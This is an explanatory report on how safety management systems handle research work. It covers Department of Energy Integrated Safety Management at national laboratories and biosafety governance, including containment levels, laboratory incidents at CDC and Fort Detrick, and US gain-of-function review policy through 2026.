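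In 1995 the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent federal body that oversees safety at nuclear weapons sites, recommended that the Department of Energy combine its many separate safety rules into one programme with clearer lines of responsibility. The department adopted this as policy in 1996, made it a contract requirement, and declared in 2000 that every site had finished the initial work.

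### Five functions and one experiment

The Department of Energy's *A Basic Overview of Integrated Safety Management* (2022) lists five core functions: define the scope of work, analyse the hazards, develop and implement controls, perform the work within those controls, and provide feedback and improvement. These functions resemble a refinery's cycle, but the department expects each site to match its rigour to the danger and complexity of the work.

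For example, a chemist might plan to test a small radioactive sample in a laboratory hood, a ventilated cabinet that draws fumes away from the user. She defines the scope by writing down what she will do, where, and with how much material. She and a radiation specialist then analyse the hazards, chiefly the risk of getting the sample on her skin or in her lungs. They choose controls, such as the hood, gloves, an air sampler near her face and a radiation check of her sleeves before she leaves. Her supervisor confirms her training and authorizes the work. She stays within the controls and stops if something comes up that nobody analysed. Afterwards she reports anything that went wrong, and somebody corrects the paperwork. Most of this goes into a "work control document", in effect a permit for the job.

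The Department of Energy's *Lessons Learned from Assessments of Work Planning and Control* (2019), a review of six laboratories, describes a researcher who became contaminated while trying to decontaminate a piece of equipment during an inspectors' visit. The permit did not allow the work. Formally, the cleaning was a new job that needed its own hazard analysis, but someone in the middle of an experiment could easily have regarded it as tidying up. A refinery fitter can see that a valve is brass instead of steel, but researchers often have no such obvious sign that their task has changed.

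### Seven weapons sites in 2006

Ten years after its recommendation, the Board wanted to know how well the system was working. For *Integrated Safety Management*, Matthews, DiNunno and colleagues (2006) examined seven sites: three research laboratories, three production plants, and the Nevada Test Site, where the laboratories carry out experiments. In two days at each site, they typically interviewed five managers and watched three operations, starting with the most senior people and ending with technicians where they worked. They compared this method to the rapid judgements in Malcolm Gladwell's *Blink*.

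The researchers saw clear improvements. Formal work planning, briefings before a job, written identification of hazards, and authorization of dangerous work had all become normal. It was less clear whether the sites were safer. The rate of injuries that cost working days had fallen by more than half in 12 years, but the rate before 1990 had been nearly 50% lower than in the early 1990s, so the fall may have done little more than return it to its earlier level. The researchers suspected an accounting change. Serious accident investigations, enforcement actions and operational emergencies had not declined. The researchers also warned managers to watch for staff who hid injuries for fear of retaliation, and for managers who downgraded incidents to protect their bonuses. Even an accurate injury rate would have been a poor guide to the risk of a major accident.

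Matthews and colleagues looked at three levels of the system. The institutional level covers the department's rules and the contractor's policies, the facility level covers the building and its safety equipment, and the activity level covers the individual job or experiment. Most of the problems were at the activity level, "particularly in research and development and nonroutine activities".

The people who wrote the planning rules often did not understand the work, and managers spent too little time where it was done. Researchers who understood the science behind their experiments saw the system as paperwork, and some worked outside the approved limits. Others wrongly assumed that the building's safety equipment would protect them from whatever they did at the bench. Two researchers had recently been injured while trying a new method of chemical synthesis, and the study attributed such accidents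 to controls that were too loose.

| Site | Main work | Serious accidents investigated since 1990 | What the visitors saw at the activity level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Alamos | Research, some manufacturing | 12 | Most researchers could identify their hazards, but informality persisted, especially in research |
| Lawrence Livermore | Research | 4 | Safety rested largely on experts' experience; workers found the planning cumbersome |
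| Sandia | Research | 1 | Skilled people, often working without an approved process |
| Nevada Test Site | Experiments far from the public | 4 | Formal habits left over from underground nuclear tests |
| Pantex | Assembling and dismantling weapons | 1 | Strict adherence to procedures, but some operators could not identify the hazards |
| Savannah River (tritium) | Loading and testing gas reservoirs | 1 | Staff understood the hazards and maintained the controls |
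| Y-12 | Making uranium parts | 5 | Good briefings, but too many violations of the rules that prevent a nuclear chain reaction |

The researchers ranked the sites and found the system much more effective at the plants than at the laboratories. They suggested that the system might be easier to run "in a consistent environment". They also pointed to the plants' industrial safety cultures, more up-to-date safety analyses and better relations with federal overseers.

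This ranking needs careful interpretation because it measured how well each site followed Integrated Safety Management, and the criteria included whether staff followed instructions explicitly and whether exemptions were rare. Factories do well on such criteria partly because their work is repetitive. The accident counts don't closely match the ranking either. Sandia had one investigation and Y-12 had five, although nobody adjusted the figures for site size or the danger of the work. The Board had also proposed the system, and the study assumed that the answer was to implement it better.

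Two of the sites suggest that research can fit these systems. The Nevada Test Site matched the plants although it ran experiments. It had a long tradition of formal control, but it also ran only one or two subcritical experiments a year (tests on nuclear material that cannot sustain a chain reaction), which left plenty of time to plan each one. The researchers singled out the Savannah River Site's way of managing research as particularly effective, and credited this to its scientists having written it themselves.

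The opposite risk arose at Pantex, where planning a campaign typically took two years and technicians then followed the procedure word for word. The plant also relied on those technicians to stop work if something unexpected happened, which is difficult to do without knowing the hazards.

Staff at both the laboratories and the manufacturing sites resented the system. Laboratory staff thought the department was forcing them to replace expert judgement with standards, while some manufacturing staff thought they had to use a system that laboratories had designed for research.

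### The broad-permit problem

The 2019 review covered inspections at Argonne, Fermilab, Idaho, Lawrence Livermore, Oak Ridge and Savannah River between January 2017 and July 2019. Inspectors from the department's independent oversight office watched research at all six. They recorded five findings, their more serious category, and 33 deficiencies. Three of the deficiencies concerned the laboratories' overall programmes, and the inspectors sorted the other 35 findings and deficiencies by core function.

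| Core function | Findings | Deficiencies | Share of the 35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Define the scope of work | 0 | 4 | 11% |
| Identify and analyse hazards | 3 | 7 | 29% |
| Develop and implement controls | 1 | 6 | 20% |
| Perform work within controls | 1 | 10 | 31% |
| Provide feedback and improvement | 0 | 3 | 9% |

The inspectors found weak descriptions of research work at all six laboratories and called defining the work the most significant shortcoming in research. Defining the work looks like a minor problem in the table because a vague description causes trouble later, when the hazard analysis misses something or a researcher does an unauthorized job, and that trouble appears in a different row.

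The worst descriptions were in broad permits, which cover many different experiments. Laboratories write them, understandably, because a permit that describes one experiment exactly needs a new review whenever the experiment changes. A broad permit gives the group a stable baseline, but it is too general to offer much guidance on any particular day's work.

Such a permit typically contained one long list of hazards and another of controls, so readers often could not tell which control belonged to which experiment. Some permits told people to "use appropriate PPE" (personal protective equipment) or sent them to a section of the safety manual. At three laboratories, an auditor would still have found signed permits for the work, but the documents had become so large and awkward that research staff seldom used them except to introduce newcomers or when an annual review was due.

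Experienced researchers could often work out the hazards from a vague permit, but visiting scientists and students were less likely to. Two students at Texas Tech had a similar problem with a limit that nobody had written down. Most laboratories also lacked an effective way for supervisors to check, before the work began, that everyone had completed the training it required.

Even so, the inspectors found that the vast majority of the research they observed was safe and stayed within its controls. They credited much of this to physical barriers such as hoods, sealed glove boxes, shielding and door interlocks. An interlock can keep an untrained person out of a laser laboratory even if the permit on the wall is much too long. This fits well with Leveson's preference for designing hazards out rather than warning people about them.

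The inspectors also compared their results with 290 incident reports that the six laboratories had filed in the two years before each visit. The reports showed the same weak spots, with hazard analysis and working within controls each a factor in 30% of them. But hazard analysis was cited in 11 of 14 reports at one laboratory and five of 101 at another. Differences that large probably come partly from how people classified the reports, so the agreement with the inspections is less reassuring than it looks.

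### Maintenance under the same system

The inspectors assessed maintenance at three of the six laboratories and found that two planned it effectively. Planners at those two defined each job well, scheduled it in advance around research and operations, and confirmed that the right people and equipment were ready. Foremen held useful briefings, and workers mostly did the job safely and knew they could stop it. Research at the same laboratories came under the same five functions and the same contractor, but its work descriptions were weak everywhere.

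This fits the idea that the system depends on work people can describe in advance. Replacing a pump has an obvious beginning and end, and somebody has usually done it before. But the contrast is only suggestive. It rests on three laboratories, the inspectors did not measure how often each kind of work went wrong, and maintenance differs from research in other ways, such as having its own planners and foremen. Maintenance had failures too. Two of the three laboratories broke the rules for locking equipment off during repairs while the inspectors were on site, and all three missed some hazards.

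### What laboratories did about it

Oak Ridge kept its broad permits, which set the outer limits of the work, but required a separate, shorter hazard analysis for each experiment under them. That analysis links particular hazards and controls to what the researcher is about to do. A qualified safety professional must also review every research safety summary, however low the risk. The Department of Energy's inspectors recommended something similar to the other laboratories, along with narrower permits and written boundaries so that researchers would know when they had left the approved work.

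Analyzing each experiment separately seems the most sensible remedy available, though there is little evidence of how much it helps. Oak Ridge was one of the six laboratories with weak work descriptions. The inspectors did not compare accidents before and after the change, and the analyses could themselves become forms that people fill in without thinking.

Savannah River set up a board to oversee how staff conducted research, and had researchers show they could do a task before relying on them to do it. Matthews and colleagues had asked for clear boundaries in 2006, arguing that researchers need looser procedures than factory workers but must still be able to recognize when their work goes beyond what has been analysed.

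The Pacific Northwest National Laboratory tied much of its safety control to individual laboratory spaces. *Integrated Safety Management System as the Basis for Work Planning and Control* (Davies, Lowry and colleagues, 2013) describes how it managed about 2,000 research projects under some 900 project managers. Each space had a "routine operating envelope", an approved range of work with its own hazards, controls and training. Project managers also answered yes-or-no questions about their projects' risks. The system used the answers to bring up standard controls, and it automatically called in specialists if the work fell outside them.

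This gives management of change a stable baseline, because a room's equipment and permitted materials change more slowly than the experiments in it. It also saves specialists from reviewing 2,000 projects in equal depth. The weak point is the questionnaire, which covers only the hazards its designers thought of. Matthews and colleagues had already found sites relying too heavily on automated hazard analysis, and one person they interviewed said that a careless user could stop thinking altogether. Davies and colleagues said that their own laboratory's system had historically emphasized process too much and people too little.

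All of these remedies fit the controls to the unit doing the work, much as Grote would expect of an organization that works in several modes. They also need someone, usually the researcher, to decide when an experiment has gone beyond the limits set for it.

### SLAC in 2026

The most recent large test is the Department of Energy's *Independent Assessment of Work Planning and Control* (2026) at SLAC, Stanford University's accelerator laboratory in California. Inspectors observed 86 activities between February and April 2026. They recorded no findings and ten deficiencies, and judged the written system generally adequate. Most of the activities were maintenance, construction, briefings and safety inspections, so the assessment is weak evidence of how well the system works for experiments.

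The evidence from SLAC is better on routine work, and some of it is unflattering. SLAC had no systematic process for controlling changes to its work documents, although its contract required one. On one construction project, the safety analyses for four subcontractors did not properly record a radiation hazard. When a radiation specialist asked about this, a construction manager added a vaguely worded note by hand, and none of the people who had approved the original analyses reviewed it. The workers also had separate radiation permits, which did list the hazard and the controls. Staff were supposed to review the hazard analysis for each work area every year, but nobody tracked whether they did. Some analyses had last been revised more than ten years earlier, and some described areas that SLAC had since repurposed or stopped using.

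The laboratory also had no way to collect workers' comments after a job. Lead paint was peeling in its plating shop, which people used routinely. A February 2016 memorandum had recommended three ways to control the contamination, but ten years later the shop had not fully adopted any of them. Nobody had tested the surfaces for lead.

The contrast between research and maintenance should not be overstated. SLAC's staff could describe most of their jobs well enough, and the inspectors praised its laser controls. The lab was weaker at keeping documents current and learning from the work, which any organization can neglect.

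### The 2026 rewrite of the rules

On 13 August 2026 the Department of Energy announced updated operating rules for its laboratories and plants, a project originally called Project Velocity. In *Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations* (2026), officials said they were removing outdated and duplicative requirements so that scientists could spend more time on science, while keeping strong protections for workers and the public. Berkeley Lab told staff in *Modernizing DOE Operating Directives Initiative* (2026) that about 58 directives would be revised or cancelled, 34 of them in the lab's own contract, and that the department was not weakening its commitment to integrated safety management.

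The core requirement, the order on Integrated Safety Management, is still in Fermilab's *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I*, which lists the orders that bind that laboratory. But on 18 August the Department of Energy and the laboratory removed the order on occurrence reporting, which had required laboratories to tell the department about events that could harm people, the environment or the department's missions. According to the department's *Occurrence Reporting and Processing of Operations Information* (2017), that order was also meant to help the whole organization learn, which is an aim of Integrated Safety Management.

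Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur asked the department's inspector general to investigate, in a letter that the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released in November. They counted 46 revised directives and four cancelled ones, and feared the changes eliminated standard reporting of occurrences and injuries. They also asked what safety analysis had justified the changes and how much the contractors had influenced them.

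The laboratories have a reasonable complaint. According to *DOE Moving Forward with Project Velocity*, by the anti-nuclear-weapons group Tri-Valley CAREs, the directors of Livermore and Los Alamos argue that regulators usually write rules in response to particular incidents, which makes the rules hard to remove even after they become a burden. The unused permits in the 2019 review show the effect of too much paperwork.

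Cutting back on incident reporting is odd, however, because the system already had too little feedback. The Department of Energy's *ORPS Fiscal Years 2022-2025 In Review* (2026) counted 4,027 occurrence reports over four years from the whole department, including its weapons plants, or about 1,000 a year. Its Office of Science, which is responsible for SLAC and Fermilab, accounted for 519. NASA's voluntary aviation reporting scheme receives more than 100 times as many reports a year as the whole department, though it covers far more people and accepts much smaller events.

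Laboratories may go on collecting reports under their own rules, and the Department of Energy evidently still expects some. Its *DOE Corporate Operating Experience Program* (2026), an order revised in the same month, requires the department's safety office to analyse occurrence reports for problems that affect several sites. That analysis gets harder if each laboratory decides what to report and how.

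The worker-safety regulation may also change. *DOE Proposes Changes to Worker Health, Safety Regulations* (2026), from AIHA, an association of occupational hygienists, describes a January proposal to remove several of the regulation's requirements as part of a push to test new nuclear reactors faster.

### Known hazards

The laboratories are the closest thing to a direct test of a safety management system in research, but they are a weaker test of how such a system handles dangers that nobody has met before. In 2019 the hazards that inspectors most often found missing from research permits were chemicals, electricity, radiation, awkward postures, falls and lifting equipment. Specialists understand all of these, but the researcher or the work planner had failed to write them down. Los Alamos did have to allow for unknown reactions in its chemical research, but the assessments contain little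 about how well it managed them.

The harm also fell mostly on the people doing the work. The trade magazine Occupational Health & Safety (2026) reported in November that a small group of workers at Sandia had received unplanned radiation doses from an experiment with tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen. Such an accident is serious for those workers, but the laboratory can recover from it.

Accidents at some of the laboratories could also hurt the public. Matthews and colleagues reported a calculation for Livermore's plutonium building that put the dose to the most exposed person off the site at about 50 rem, twice the department's guideline, after an accident in which no safety system reduced it. Analysts can make such an estimate before they know what experiments the building will hold, because the dose depends mainly on how much plutonium is inside and how it could escape. A laboratory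 can therefore limit the worst case by limiting the plutonium, even if its permits are vague. Other research may lack this advantage, since limiting the amount of a virus does not limit the worst case if the virus becomes more dangerous during the experiment.

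## How does biosafety manage research on agents that are not yet understood?

The Department of Energy's inspectors could name nearly every hazard that researchers had left off their permits, but a biologist often can't name the hazards of a newly discovered virus, because nobody yet knows how easily it spreads, how often it kills, or whether any drug works against it. Biosafety, the practice of protecting laboratory staff and the public from dangerous organisms, handles this by choosing from a few standard sets of precautions before these facts are known and revising the choice as researchers learn more.

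### Grading the organism and grading the room

Biologists use two scales with four steps each. A risk group describes the organism. A containment level, which US laboratories call a biosafety level, describes the room and how people work in it.

| Step | Risk group | Containment level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to make healthy adults ill | Open benches, hand washing |
| 2 | Illness that is rarely serious and that doctors can often prevent or treat | Restricted access; a ventilated safety cabinet for steps that could create a spray |
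| 3 | Serious or fatal illness that doctors may be able to prevent or treat | Cabinets for all open work, air that flows inwards, two sets of self-closing doors |
| 4 | Serious or fatal illness, usually with no vaccine or treatment | An isolated zone, with air-supplied suits or fully sealed cabinets |

The assessment starts with the risk group, but the containment level also depends on the procedure.

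When biologists know too little about an organism to assign it a biosafety level, they judge it provisionally by its relatives. Under US guidance, an organism closely related to one that needs level 4 must be handled at level 4 until there is enough evidence to confirm or change that level. For an altered organism, assessors start with the parent's risk group and then consider what the alteration might do. They raise the level if there is evidence that the strain is more dangerous, and may lower it if there is evidence that the strain is weaker. For example, laboratories may handle the weakened yellow fever strain used in vaccines at level 2, while the natural virus belongs at level 3.

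Biologists choose a room that would contain the organism if it turned out to be about as dangerous as its most harmful relative. As with experimental aircraft, they don't have to predict exactly what will go wrong.

### A new coronavirus in January 2020

Chinese scientists published the genome of a new coronavirus on 11 January 2020. It resembled the virus behind the 2003 SARS outbreak, which killed about one in ten people known to have caught it. After that outbreak ended, laboratory staff in Singapore, Taiwan and Beijing caught SARS at work. The Beijing infections spread to people outside the laboratory, one of whom died.

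The new virus had no vaccine or proven treatment, and there was little evidence about how it spread. China's health commission and a UK advisory committee each provisionally put it in the second most dangerous of four categories, which is numbered 2 in China and 3 in the UK.

Authorities then set precautions by procedure. The World Health Organization advised in February that laboratories could test patients' samples at level 2, with extra care, but should grow the virus only in rooms with inward airflow, at what most countries call level 3. A culture produces far more virus than a swab contains. Few hospitals have level 3 rooms, so requiring them for every sample would also have severely limited testing.

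In June 2020 the European Union classified SARS-CoV-2 in risk group 3, requiring biosafety level 3 for growing the virus but allowing level 2 for diagnostic work that did not grow it. Well after vaccines arrived, US guidance still recommended level 3 for growing it. In November 2021 US regulators added deliberately made hybrids of SARS-CoV and SARS-CoV-2 to the federal list of select agents, which are subject to strict controls.

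### Who decides, and who can relax the decision

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research, requires institutions that receive its funding for genetic engineering to have an institutional biosafety committee. The committee has at least five members, two of them from outside the institution. A researcher describes the organism, the planned alteration, the procedures and the proposed containment level, and the committee must approve riskier work before it begins. This approval is a hold point like NASA's before a launch, but it applies to a single experiment.

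Under NIH's present rules, which NIH (2026) compares with its proposed ones, a committee can raise a project's containment level by itself but needs NIH's approval to lower it. The person who wants fewer precautions therefore has to produce the evidence, whereas on the night before Challenger's launch Thiokol's engineers had to produce evidence for more caution.

Regulators can relax biosafety precautions as evidence accumulates. NIH issued its first rules on recombinant DNA in 1976, when scientists feared that genetic engineering might create new diseases, and began relaxing them within two years as experience and new experiments made the worst outcomes look unlikely. NIH had better grounds than NASA for relying on a clean safety record, because scientists had also studied why the feared harm was unlikely.

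The present rules cover only genetically engineered material. A scientist who grew the new coronavirus as it came from a patient would not have needed a committee's approval under them, although many universities require it anyway. A draft that NIH published in August 2026 would extend the rules to toxins and to natural organisms that cause human disease. It would also let one committee member approve some low-risk work, so that committees have more time for the rest.

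NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) asked whether risk groups are still a useful starting point when researchers are modifying the agent. The question is fair, since a risk group describes the parent agent, and the modification may be the whole reason for concern. Comments closed on 19 October. In mid-November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of rule changes for researchers, still described the draft as under consideration.

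### What ISO 35001 adds

A containment level sets out how people should work in a laboratory, and a committee decides which level each project needs. Neither guarantees that anybody repairs the drains, checks that staff follow the rules, or learns from mistakes. *Biorisk management for laboratories and other related organisations* (2019), published by the International Organization for Standardization as ISO 35001, is meant to fill this gap with a full safety management system. The system covers both biosafety and biosecurity (protection against theft and misuse).

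Much of biosafety management would be familiar to a refinery manager because it follows the same working cycle as refinery safety management. The parts specific to biology include a worker health programme, an inventory of biological materials, rules for decontamination and transport, and checks on staff reliability. A biorisk management committee and an adviser support the managers.

Keeping an inventory of stored agents is harder than it sounds. In July 2014, a worker clearing a cold-storage room on NIH's campus found forgotten vials of smallpox virus from the 1950s, some of which still held live virus.

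Laboratories have been slow to adopt the standard. Morris (2024), in *Worth the risk?*, reported that Indonesia was the only country where a laboratory could get a recognized certificate, and that few laboratories anywhere had sought one. Some Australian laboratories had adopted parts of the standard without a certificate. The obstacles included the cost of meeting the infrastructure requirements and the commitment needed from senior managers.

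Morris also described a study of 11 Indonesian university laboratories, in which researchers scored each one against 202 items from the standard. The laboratories consistently did worst on performance evaluation, mainly because most had never carried out an internal audit. They had adopted the standard without the checking that is the busiest part of an airline's safety management system.

There is very little evidence about whether ISO 35001 prevents accidents. Morris cites research suggesting that safety management systems improve safety, but that research covered OHSAS 18001, an older standard for general workplace safety, not infections or escapes. Too few laboratories are certified for a comparison of accident rates to show much yet.

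### Anthrax and influenza at CDC

In June 2014 a scientist at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in Atlanta prepared samples from eight kinds of dangerous bacteria, including the one that causes anthrax, for a machine that identifies bacteria quickly. CDC's *Report on the potential exposure to anthrax* records that the scientist prepared them at containment level 3. Believing the bacteria were dead, the scientist passed the samples to laboratories at lower containment. Eight days after the preparation, a colleague noticed bacteria growing on a plate left over from the original check for live bacteria.

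CDC monitored about 75 staff and gave them antibiotics, according to CIDRAP's *CDC probes anthrax exposure at its research labs*, and nobody fell ill. In its review, the agency mainly blamed the lack of a written study plan approved by senior scientists. The scientist had used an unapproved method for killing the anthrax bacterium, and a dangerous strain where a harmless one would have done.

Earlier that year, CDC's influenza laboratory had contaminated a mild bird flu virus with the dangerous H5N1 strain and sent it to an Agriculture Department laboratory, where chickens unexpectedly died. CDC's investigators thought the contamination most likely happened because a scientist did not follow established best practice and the team had no approved protocol for the work. Everyone who handled the virus did so at enhanced level 3, so the accident probably endangered nobody. But the influenza staff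 learned of the contamination in May and did not tell the agency's leaders until July, partly because they did not understand the reporting rules.

After the anthrax incident, CDC promised a single point of accountability for laboratory safety across the agency, according to ISHN's *CDC director releases after action report on recent anthrax incident*. ICAO asks airlines for the same thing. CDC also did not let the laboratory involved work with the most tightly controlled agents until it had passed a series of reviews.

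### Fort Detrick

The US Army's infectious disease institute at Fort Detrick, Maryland, studies Ebola and other agents at biosafety levels 3 and 4. In May 2018, a flood wrecked the steam plant that sterilized its wastewater. The institute stopped work for months, then restarted with a chemical treatment system that required new procedures inside the laboratories. In June 2019, CDC inspectors found that staff did not follow the new procedures consistently, that some lacked up-to-date training, and that the new equipment leaked. The Army said the leaks had stayed inside the building. In July, CDC suspended the institute's research on the most dangerous agents, and full work did not resume until the following spring.

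This was almost a textbook failure of management of change, the discipline that refineries learned from Flixborough. Wastewater had also caused one of the most expensive laboratory escapes on record. Morris writes that investigators traced a 2007 outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease in southern England to broken pipes at Pirbright, where scientists were working with the virus.

In 2015 the US Defense Department found that an Army laboratory in Utah had been sending out live anthrax that its staff thought they had killed. According to CIDRAP's *Poor inactivation, testing blamed for DoD anthrax errors*, the department's reviewers found that scientists generally lacked the technical information to write fully effective procedures for killing the spores and testing whether any had survived.

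| Incident | Main cause | Should a working safety management system have caught it? |
|---|---|---|
| CDC anthrax, 2014 | Nobody reviewed a new use of a killing method | Yes, before the work began |
| CDC influenza, 2014 | Careless handling, no approved protocol | The delay in reporting, certainly; the contamination, probably, if someone had tested the virus before shipping it |
| Fort Detrick, 2019 | Staff did not consistently follow procedures for a new treatment system | Yes, through training and checks before restarting |
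| Pirbright, 2007 | Broken pipes | Yes, through inspection and repair |
| Defense Department anthrax, found in 2015 | Procedures rested on incomplete science | Only in part; nobody had a reliable procedure to enforce |

Most of these failures involved well-known organisms and ordinary duties. Accidents of this kind are largely management problems, and a safety management system is a good remedy for a missing study plan. But the five cases don't show that biosafety's problems in general are mostly managerial. In all of them people lost track of an agent they already knew was dangerous, and none involved an experiment whose result was more dangerous than expected.

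### When the result is the hazard

Australian researchers trying to control mouse plagues altered a mousepox virus to make mice infertile. In 2001 they reported that the virus instead killed mice that normally resist mousepox, including some that had been vaccinated. Mousepox does not infect people, and the altered virus did not escape. But mousepox is related to smallpox, and other scientists worried that the published result might help someone make a human virus that could overcome a vaccine.

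Ten years later, teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States announced that they had produced forms of H5N1 bird flu that could pass between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Both teams worked in enhanced level 3 laboratories. Supporters thought the results would help health agencies recognize dangerous strains in nature and prepare vaccines. Critics thought an accident or someone copying the work could start a pandemic. A US advisory board asked the journals to leave out key details but later changed its mind, and both papers appeared in 2012. Yandell reported in *Regulating Dangerous Research* that influenza researchers voluntarily stopped such work until January 2013.

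Much of the argument was about how likely an escape was. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby used a record of four infections in about 2,000 laboratory-years of US work at level 3, or about 0.2% per laboratory per year. They multiplied this by a 5% to 60% chance that an infected worker would start a pandemic, which gave a risk of roughly 0.01% to 0.1% per laboratory-year. Since a pandemic could kill millions or even more than a billion people, the expected toll was between 2,000 and 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year. Fouchier replied with a calculation based on the precautions in his own laboratory, such as vaccinated staff and extra barriers. He estimated that an infection that spread would happen less than once in billions of years.

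The gap between these estimates is many orders of magnitude wider than the one between NASA's engineers and managers, and no record of safe operation can settle the disagreement. Lipsitch and Inglesby assumed that the laboratory was about as fallible as other level 3 laboratories. Fouchier assumed that its safeguards would work as designed and would fail independently of each other. The incidents at CDC and Fort Detrick, both highly regarded institutions, are stronger evidence against Fouchier's assumption than against Lipsitch and Inglesby's, though neither estimate deserves much confidence.

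### Review rules since 2012

The ferret studies prompted the US government to review what some research might produce, as well as how safely it would be done.

| Year | What the government reviewed or stopped | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 and 2014 | "Dual-use" research, meaning useful work that others could misuse, on 15 listed agents and toxins | Replaced |
| 2014 | New funding for experiments expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to people | Government lifted the pause in December 2017 |
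| 2017 | Proposals expected to create enhanced versions of potential pandemic pathogens; a health department panel reviewed them | Replaced |
| 2024 | A broader range of agents and experiments, with institutions screening them first | President Trump ordered a replacement in May 2025, a day before the policy was due to take effect |
| 2025 | Federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research, which makes an agent more harmful or more transmissible | Suspension continues until agencies carry out the 2026 policy |
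| 2026 | Any biological agent, judged by seven kinds of outcome | In force, but incomplete |

The early rules had clear limits but covered little research. The Scientist's *Dangerous Research Regs Released* described the 2014 institutional policy, whose 15 agents included Ebola and H5N1. Such a list would not have included mousepox or an undiscovered coronavirus. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine critical of the policies, wrote that the panel set up in 2017 reviewed only a handful of experiments and allowed almost all of them. It also complained that NIH had continued to fund work on SARS-like viruses in Wuhan during the 2014 pause. NIH maintained that this work did not meet the definition of the experiments it had paused, so the dispute was partly about who got to apply the definition.

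The 2024 policy was meant to be clearer. It was broader than the older rules but, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center's *White House overhauls rules for risky pathogen studies* (2024), narrower than a proposal from the previous year. Zimmer and Mueller (2024) reported that Lipsitch, a long-standing critic of government policy, gave it an A minus but was disappointed that the public would not get detailed information about the reviews. Gillum, Knight and Vogel (2025) studied how biosafety practitioners interpreted the policy, which the government had dropped by then.

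### What is in force in late 2026

The government issued the current policy, the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that "seeks, achieves, or has a substantial risk of achieving" any of seven outcomes, if significant harm to society could follow. The outcomes are:

- making an agent more harmful
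- weakening immunity or vaccines against it
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
- changing which hosts or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct agent.

Research that could lead to one of these outcomes can still receive funding, but only after review. The lead researcher judges whether the proposal falls into this category and attests to that judgment in writing. If it does, the researcher and an institutional review entity with at least five expert members weigh the risks and benefits and plan changes to the experiment that will keep it out of the banned category. A single national body, independent of the agencies that fund the work, then makes a recommendation, within 90 days if possible.

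The duties continue after funding is awarded. If the work at any time appears to meet the definition of banned research, the researcher must stop immediately and notify the institution and the funding agency within 24 hours. An institution that fails to recognize and report an unexpected result of this kind can lose its current funding and become ineligible for federal life-science funding for up to five years.

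Much of this is not yet operating. The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the national body and 120 days, until 17 November, to issue guidance to institutions, though another passage allows 180 days for agency guidance. Institutions have until mid-January 2027 to set up their review entities. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) said that projects the agency had already flagged would stay paused until it set its own requirements, and Harvard Medical School's list still showed them as paused in mid-November. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese account of the dispute, put the number of these projects at 40, about half of them on tuberculosis.

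In late 2026, researchers work under a ban and a stopgap suspension instead of a working review process. The older containment rules and the separate federal regulations on the most dangerous agents still apply.

### What review of results can do that containment cannot

Reviewing an experiment's foreseeable results can prevent anyone from making a dangerous organism that would otherwise have to be contained. This matters most where failure is unrecoverable. Review can also consider the risks of the knowledge that research produces. A level 4 laboratory would have contained the mousepox virus but done nothing about the risks from the published paper, whereas the 2026 policy includes "information hazard" among the possible harms.

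The duty to stop also fills a gap in management of change, which usually starts a review only when somebody proposes a change. Under the 2026 policy, a dangerous surprise is enough to start one.

Review before the work starts depends on foresight much more than containment does. The ferret teams set out to learn whether bird flu could become transmissible between mammals, so any competent reviewer could have foreseen the result. The mousepox team expected infertile mice. They would probably have attested in good faith that their work was harmless, and the duty to stop would have applied only after they had made the virus. Advance review is therefore strongest against risks that researchers take deliberately, and laboratories still need containment for the rest.

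### Vague triggers

The seven outcomes apply to any organism, so the policy no longer misses an agent because nobody had listed it. But researchers have to decide what counts as a "substantial risk" and as "significant negative societal consequences". The policy defines a potential outcome as one that experts would expect with "non-trivial likelihood", but one careful expert could easily take that to mean 1% and another 20%.

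Lipsitch, who wanted tighter controls, thought the policy might turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, a biosafety expert at Johns Hopkins, told the same reporters that the policy was meant to discourage all infectious disease research. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reports that the American Society for Microbiology argued that banning such broad categories would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, and that the government should invest in facilities and training instead.

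The tuberculosis projects support the critics' case. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic, although a strain that resisted every drug would be serious. Scientists often have to study drug resistance to design better drugs, and the wording does not make clear when that becomes unacceptable. Agency guidance with worked examples could fix some of this, as the CSB wanted for chemists after the Texas Tech explosion. The thresholds that AI developers set for dangerous capabilities raise a similar problem.

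### Researchers judging their own work

The researcher who proposes an experiment makes the first judgement about it. They usually know the most about the work, but their grant, their career and several colleagues' salaries depend on the answer. The institution's review entity must exclude members with conflicts of interest, but the institution itself also benefits from the grant.

Under the policy, funding agencies must examine the attestations on every proposal they are considering, and the national body may audit up to 25% of the negative ones each year. An undeclared project that got past the agency would have at least a 75% chance of escaping that year's random audit. Heavy penalties should discourage deliberate lies, but they may do less to prevent good-faith optimism like that of Thiokol's engineers, who were mostly honest when they signed off on eroded O-rings. Punishing people for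 failing to recognize a hazard could make them reluctant to look closely at an ambiguous result.

Biosafety review would improve if someone outside the research group made the first judgement on any experiment that alters a pathogen, using facts supplied by the researcher. This would be cheaper than assigning an independent reviewer to every project, which would also be slow.

### Research that the government does not fund

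US review rules have mostly applied to federally funded research, although the source of funding doesn't change how dangerous a virus is. In 2022, Boston University researchers drew criticism for a study of an altered coronavirus, and university officials said the rules didn't cover it because the government had not funded it, according to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Questions grow over rules governing risky pathogen research*.

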